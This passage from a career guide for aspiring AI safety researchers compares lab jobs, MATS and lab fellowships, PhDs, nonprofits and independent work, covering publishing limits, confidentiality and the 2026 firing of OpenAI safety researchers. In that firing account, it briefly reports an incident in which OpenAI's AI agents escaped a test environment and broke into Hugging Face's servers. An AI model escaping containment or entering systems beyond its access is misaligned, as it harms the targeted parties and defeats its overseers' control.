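A lab can also end the agenda it assigned to a newcomer, even if they joined for that work. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people, after several senior members left. CTech, citing the Financial Times, reported that in August 2026 the company also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the risks of its models.

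Limits on publishing can hurt a junior researcher more than a senior one. Nanda described a paper as "a portable credential", because employers who have time to read good work care little about where the person did it. A senior researcher already has papers to show. A junior researcher who spends two years on confidential work may have learned as much as one who published, but can prove it only through the lab's name and colleagues' references. The name helps a great deal, but people who did mediocre work at the lab can use it too.

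Chughtai found that labs make it difficult to publish papers and release code, and a commenter added that a lab sometimes refuses permission altogether. In 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team generally didn't discuss unpublished research or collaborate with outsiders, but Anthropic's alignment science team and Google DeepMind's interpretability team were more open. Senior staff face these limits too. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, gave publishing constraints as one reason for leaving, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

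### Speaking, and leaving

Some restrictions last after the job ends. According to 80,000 Hours, before May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreements existed. OpenAI stopped this after a public outcry. Shortly afterwards, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported their broader complaint that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks.

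Shares can restrict people even without such an agreement. Employees usually receive them over several years, so those who leave early give some up. People who can't sell their shares when they leave still profit if the company does well, and a government or independent evaluator may hesitate to hire someone with that conflict of interest to help regulate or test the company.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes OpenAI's statement on 9 October that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling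 sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also reports Balesni's belief that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI also said it had found a pattern of misconduct but didn't give specific reasons, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak said the company told him verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face incident. He had been the technical contact for METR and said talking to it was his job.

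Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered the allegations in more detail in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. They wrote that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. She then accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported this within minutes. All three denied leaking to the press.

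Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has given few details and the researchers are defending their own conduct. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes a similar, earlier dispute involving Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov.

All three were experienced. Korbak had a PhD and had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. If their account is correct, even experienced people with their managers' support can misjudge what a lab allows. OpenAI's account, if correct, means its rules on information are strict enough to end a career there. Either way, a junior should get written permission before discussing unpublished work with anyone outside the lab.

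### What safeguards can do

80,000 Hours mainly advises people who join a lab to stay in close contact with others who want to reduce catastrophic risks. It suggests keeping friends outside the company and, where possible, spending some working time with an outside safety group. These friends may notice a change in the newcomer's views before the newcomer does. But they can't judge confidential evidence they haven't seen, so they may think the newcomer's views have drifted when the newcomer has actually learned something. The newcomer can also absorb their opinions. The October dismissals suggest that working with outside groups can be risky too if the company's rules are unclear.

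The charity also tells employees to keep asking what their work is for, and to act if the job changes. It has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who had applied for jobs aimed at reducing risk. An employee can refuse such a move or raise a concern, and colleagues will listen more closely to somebody who does the job well. But refusing or objecting is unlikely to change the company's direction. Several senior safety staff left OpenAI in 2024 because they did not get the support they wanted, and a junior employee has less influence than they had.

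Someone with enough savings to live for a year without a salary, not counting unsold shares, can quit when the work starts to look harmful. Savings don't help a person who no longer sees the harm, which is why the charity wants people to keep outside influences as well as money. Savings also can't undo work already done, make up for papers the lab didn't allow, or release anyone from a confidentiality agreement. A newcomer can best deal with those limits before signing the contract, by asking what the team has published recently and what employees must agree to when they leave.

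## How fellowships, PhDs and other routes compare

Newcomers can avoid some of these limits by doing a fellowship or PhD instead of joining a lab's staff. Fellows and PhD students can usually publish their work, and they have no shares to lose by leaving. But they may get less help with engineering, and many fellowships and PhD programs are as competitive as lab jobs.

### Eighteen hours with a mentor

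MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a nonprofit that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, fellows work 40 hours a week, receive $19,200 in total and should expect at least one hour a week with their mentor. MATS also provides housing, travel and weekday meals. Its research managers meet most fellows every week to help with planning and stalled projects.

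Nanda takes on about eight fellows at a time, in pairs that each work on one project. He meets each pair for 90 minutes a week, or 18 hours over 12 weeks. Each fellow works 480 hours in that time, so they spend less than 4% of it with Nanda, always with their partner. Some mentors offer more time. One mentor listed in MATS's *Summer 2026* programme offers each fellow an hour one-on-one and a two-hour group meeting every week, which would total 36 hours over 12 weeks.

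Fellows can still learn a good deal about research taste in eighteen hours. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda describes helping fellows recognise dead ends, think of other explanations for their results and judge when the evidence is strong enough. If he also gives his reasons, the fellows can try to predict his advice before the next meeting.

Fellows will learn much less about engineering from him, since he often doesn't read their code and, as he told 80,000 Hours, just hopes it isn't full of bugs. Code at the retailer that Emanuel and colleagues studied usually had two reviewers, but a MATS fellow may have only a partner and an AI tool. Fellows also won't learn to work in a codebase that hundreds of people share. The programme is only long enough for about one paper, so they see just one choice of project succeed or fail.

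In January 2026 MATS reported that about 75% of fellows continued into an extension of 6 to 12 months, which makes their whole stay roughly 9 to 15 months. The extension now pays $7,680 a month. MATS expects these fellows to work with a lot of autonomy, so the extra months give them more practice at making decisions but not necessarily much more time with a mentor.

Fellows have some choice over what they work on. They apply to a stream, which is a group of projects built around the research agenda of one or more mentors. Most then work out their own project with a mentor in the first few weeks. This probably suits someone who wants to try leading a project but isn't ready to come up with a whole research agenda.

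The main obstacle is getting in. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of the programme's data, counted 2,203 applicants for summer 2026. MATS made offers to 126 (5.7%). The rate was slightly higher among people who applied to the empirical track, at 107 of 1,683 (6.4%). Someone who can't get a lab job therefore can't count on MATS as a fallback, though MATS encourages people to reapply and says it often accepts candidates who have applied several times.

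### Whether MATS trains people or finds them

By September 2025, seven of the roughly 50 people Nanda had mentored were doing interpretability research at frontier labs. Two others led research teams at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. But these numbers don't measure how much his fellows learned from him, because he chooses them very carefully.

Applicants for his early 2026 group first spent about 12 hours on a research problem and sent him a write-up. He planned to invite about 32 of them to a paid five-week trial, ending with two weeks of full-time research in pairs, and to keep the eight or so with the best projects. Anyone who passes such a trial has already shown they can do research. Some of his earlier fellows, including Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels, had written several good interpretability papers before they worked with him. Conmy, one of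 the seven, now leads an applied interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

In one 2025 cohort, five of Nanda's eight fellows had minimal experience of interpretability when they started, and he thought they were doing very well by the halfway point. They must have learned a lot about it during the programme, but they might have learned nearly as much in another good job.

Seven in 50 isn't a success rate either, because recent fellows had barely had time to find jobs and some people may have preferred to work elsewhere. Estimating the effect of the training would require comparing fellows who only just got in with candidates who only just missed. That comparison would probably understate the effect of Nanda's teaching, because he also helps people who fail the trial. After one trial, he helped eight to ten of them write papers, and five found other MATS mentors.

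The figures for the whole programme have the same weakness. MATS has 631 alumni and says 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. People who apply to an AI safety fellowship already want such work, and many would have found it anyway.

However, MATS isn't especially good at predicting from applications who will do well. MATS (2026), another unsigned analysis of the same data, found that the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in, but not how highly mentors rated them afterwards. Coding skill may still matter, because people with low scores were less likely to get in, so the ratings mostly compare fellows who could already code.

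In a 2025 survey by MATS, 32 alumni said the program had increased their research or technical skill, 30 said it had strengthened their CV, 24 credited it with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Only 123 people answered the survey, and those with successful careers were probably more likely to reply. Still, the answers suggest that a fellowship can lead to a job partly by helping employers notice people who were already good.

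### Fellowships run by the labs

Anthropic runs a similar programme with its own staff as mentors. It offered the groups starting in May and July 2026 four months of full-time research at $3,850 a week, about $65,000 in all, plus roughly $15,000 a month for computing. Applicants had to be fluent in Python but didn't need research experience. They also needed permission to work in the US, UK or Canada because Anthropic couldn't sponsor visas for fellows, whereas MATS supports J1 visas for people coming to the US.

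Anthropic reports that over 80% of fellows in earlier groups produced papers and over 40% received full-time offers. Anthropic chose these fellows and watched them work for months before deciding whom to hire, so the programme also serves as a long job interview. The 40% isn't comparable to Nanda's seven in 50, because it counts offers from the company running the programme, while Nanda's figure counts people in one kind of research job at any frontier lab.

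OpenAI has started a pilot Safety Fellowship that provides a monthly stipend, computing and mentors. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce something substantial, such as a paper or dataset. Google DeepMind researchers, including Nanda, mentor through MATS.

Fellows at Anthropic and OpenAI get regular advice from people who work on frontier models, which is one of the main benefits of a staff job. They get much less experience of the labs' engineering. Anthropic's fellows mostly use open models and public tools, and OpenAI's fellows have no access to its internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. A fellow may therefore learn how a lab researcher judges an experiment without learning how to get a safety measure into a product.

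Working outside the lab's systems also has advantages. Both programmes aim for public results, so fellows are more likely than staff to leave with a paper that other employers can read. Fellows can find out whether they like working with a lab's researchers before they hold its shares or depend on its salary.

Some of the worries about a staff job also apply to fellowships. Anthropic's mentors pitch projects, and fellows choose among them and shape the details, so a fellow with an unusual idea may have to put it aside. Fellows hoping for a job offer also have a reason to agree with their mentor, which could make it harder to keep an independent view of the risks.

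A fellow's work may also speed up AI development. Anthropic began the programme with plans for 10 to 15 fellows working only on safety. By September 2026 it had five tracks, including reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). Faster training systems help developers build more powerful models as well as safer ones. An applicant to either of these tracks should ask what the project is for, as they would with a staff job.

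The word "residency" can also mislead beginners. The residencies Gleave recommended in 2020 were training posts, but the one Anthropic advertised in autumn 2026 is for professors, founders and very senior engineers, and pays at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year.

### The PhD

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, makes the fullest case for academia and mainly presents Gleave's opinions. He recommends a PhD to people who want to become research leads, which he thinks typically takes around five years, but advises aspiring research contributors to join a great engineering team.

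Gleave's argument depends on freedom as well as mentoring. A PhD student usually has funding for three to five years and, with a relaxed supervisor, can work on almost anything. He thinks this is long enough to try two or more risky agendas. A research engineer at a lab is more likely to work on a manager's ideas, and a MATS fellow has time for only one or two projects. Gleave admits that many PhD students waste the freedom on safe, incremental papers.

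One commenter on the post objected that many PhDs teach bad methods, reward unclear writing and sometimes encourage fraud, and thought almost any other job would be better preparation than a PhD under a supervisor who doesn't do honest, high-quality work. Gleave agreed that applicants should avoid such supervisors, but replied that students also learn from classes, labmates, postdocs and peer review. He said a PhD trains people in basic habits, such as comparing a new method with a simple baseline, repeating an experiment with different random starting points and reporting the uncertainty. He often found these habits missing in safety research by people without a PhD or a close mentor.

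Gleave had seen plenty of people become good researchers despite a poor supervisor. He noted that PhD admissions might explain much of this, because universities pick promising people. His evidence, like the counts of MATS alumni, therefore doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of selection.

PhD students also learn little about whether a successful project would make AI safer, unless people around them care about that question. Gleave suggests that they make up for this by attending safety conferences, doing internships or spending time in a shared office with safety researchers. He warns that many PhD students have poor mental health and get little support, though he has the impression that independent researchers and staff at some nonprofits may be just as badly off.

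Gleave writes that starting a PhD feels like getting richer to a new graduate but is a massive pay cut for someone leaving industry. He thinks a year or two as an engineer can be good preparation for a PhD, and advises people who do this to keep to a strict budget so they can still afford to leave.

A five-year PhD may take too long. Gleave says it looks unattractive to anyone who expects AI to transform the world within five years, but much better to someone who expects that to take ten, since they would have about five years left to lead research. A student who starts in autumn 2027 would become a research lead in about 2032. By then AI may do most of what research contributors do now. That could make a lead's judgement more valuable, unless AI also learns to choose good projects.

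Starting a PhD is less of a gamble if the student is willing to leave early. Nanda, who never did a PhD and jokes that not wasting five years on one was the most important thing he did, told 80,000 Hours that people often wrongly assume they have to finish. He sees a PhD as a place to learn, and thinks a student should leave if a serious research organisation offers a job they expect to go better. Students can often easily take a year's leave first.

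Nanda's example is Josh Engels, an interpretability PhD student who had already done excellent work when Nanda persuaded him to leave a few years early and join his team at Google DeepMind. Nanda admitted he was "very biased" about this. Engels had also been one of his MATS fellows, so he could count as a success for both MATS and academia.

Nanda and Gleave disagree less than this suggests. Nanda also thinks a PhD is often a better place than industry to learn to set a new agenda, because few people can stop students from doing what they want. They differ mainly over how long to stay. Engels could leave easily only after his papers had impressed Nanda, so someone who may leave after two years should have work to show by then.

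### Nonprofits, government institutes and working alone

A newcomer can join an established safety team at a nonprofit rather than at a company that builds frontier models. Redwood Research works on AI control, and METR measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, said METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, thinks many researchers have more freedom outside the frontier companies. But companies may ignore outsiders' work or find that it doesn't suit their products. Nanda thinks Redwood and METR handle this well because they talk to lab staff throughout a project.

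A new employee may have less of that freedom than the organisation does. Gleave writes that nonprofits such as Redwood and METR often have set agendas, and that many of their staff are fairly junior and may not be able to mentor well. His description may be out of date, and staff from both organisations have since mentored at MATS. He still thinks an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit is probably better than a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety.

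The UK's AI Security Institute has hired people who learned research elsewhere. Joseph Bloom leads its work on model transparency, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, and Nanda mentored him at MATS. Bloom had also maintained a widely used interpretability software package. His career shows that a fellowship and public work can lead to a senior government job, but it doesn't show whether the institute would train a beginner well. Applicants to the institute, METR or Redwood should ask how much time senior staff spend with new people, as they would at a lab.

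Independent researchers have the most freedom but usually the least help. Gleave thinks most people become less motivated when they work alone, and notes that even entrepreneurs, who tend to be unusually determined, are told to find a co-founder. Working without a mentor also means slower feedback, though he thinks this matters less in a field like interpretability, where experiments give quick results. He thinks most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week, and that occasional comments on a document aren't enough.

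Nanda's application task is a quick way for someone to find out whether this suits them. They can spend 12 hours on a small problem, write up what they learned and compare the result with the successful examples he has published. He says candidates are often surprised by how much they get done, and that some he turned down enjoyed it enough to pursue research anyway. But the task doesn't show whether someone can stay motivated for a year, which is much harder than working hard for a weekend.

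Nanda advises people working alone to ask for help from a paper's first author or someone who recently joined a team, because well-known researchers get too many emails. A short, specific question is more likely to get an answer than a request for mentorship.

The MATS Residency offers 6 to 24 months of supported research to people who already have a research agenda. It takes up to 30 people a year, so only a few can join it instead of working alone.

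### Before accepting a place

Nanda complains that junior people know far less about a team than the people hiring them do. He suggests that applicants ask current members how much time their supervisor gives them, what the supervisor's faults are, and what they gain from working with that person.

Vague answers about time are a bad sign. If members meet their supervisor for less than Gleave's minimum of an hour every other week, a beginner should find out who else helps them. A supervisor's lack of time may matter less if a postdoc or senior engineer gives good advice every day. But if members can't remember anyone changing their plans or finding a mistake in their work, they probably aren't getting much teaching.

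Which answers matter most depends on what a person wants to learn. Someone who wants to learn engineering will want to ask who would review their code and how often. It's a bad sign if nobody would. A good programmer who wants to become a research lead can do without code review, but will want to ask who chose each of the team's recent projects. If managers chose them all, the job probably won't offer much practice at choosing projects.

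Applicants should also ask recent recruits what they can do now that they couldn't do when they joined. A team can have excellent researchers because it hires them, without making anyone better. Applicants should also speak to people who have left, because those who stay are more likely to be happy there.

Nanda has heard of PhD supervisors who delay their students' graduation to get more work out of them, so applicants should ask when recent students finished and what they did next. When Nanda isn't sure that his team is someone's best option, he tells them so. Applicants can ask any prospective manager what kind of person would be better off elsewhere, and should be wary if the manager can't think of anyone.
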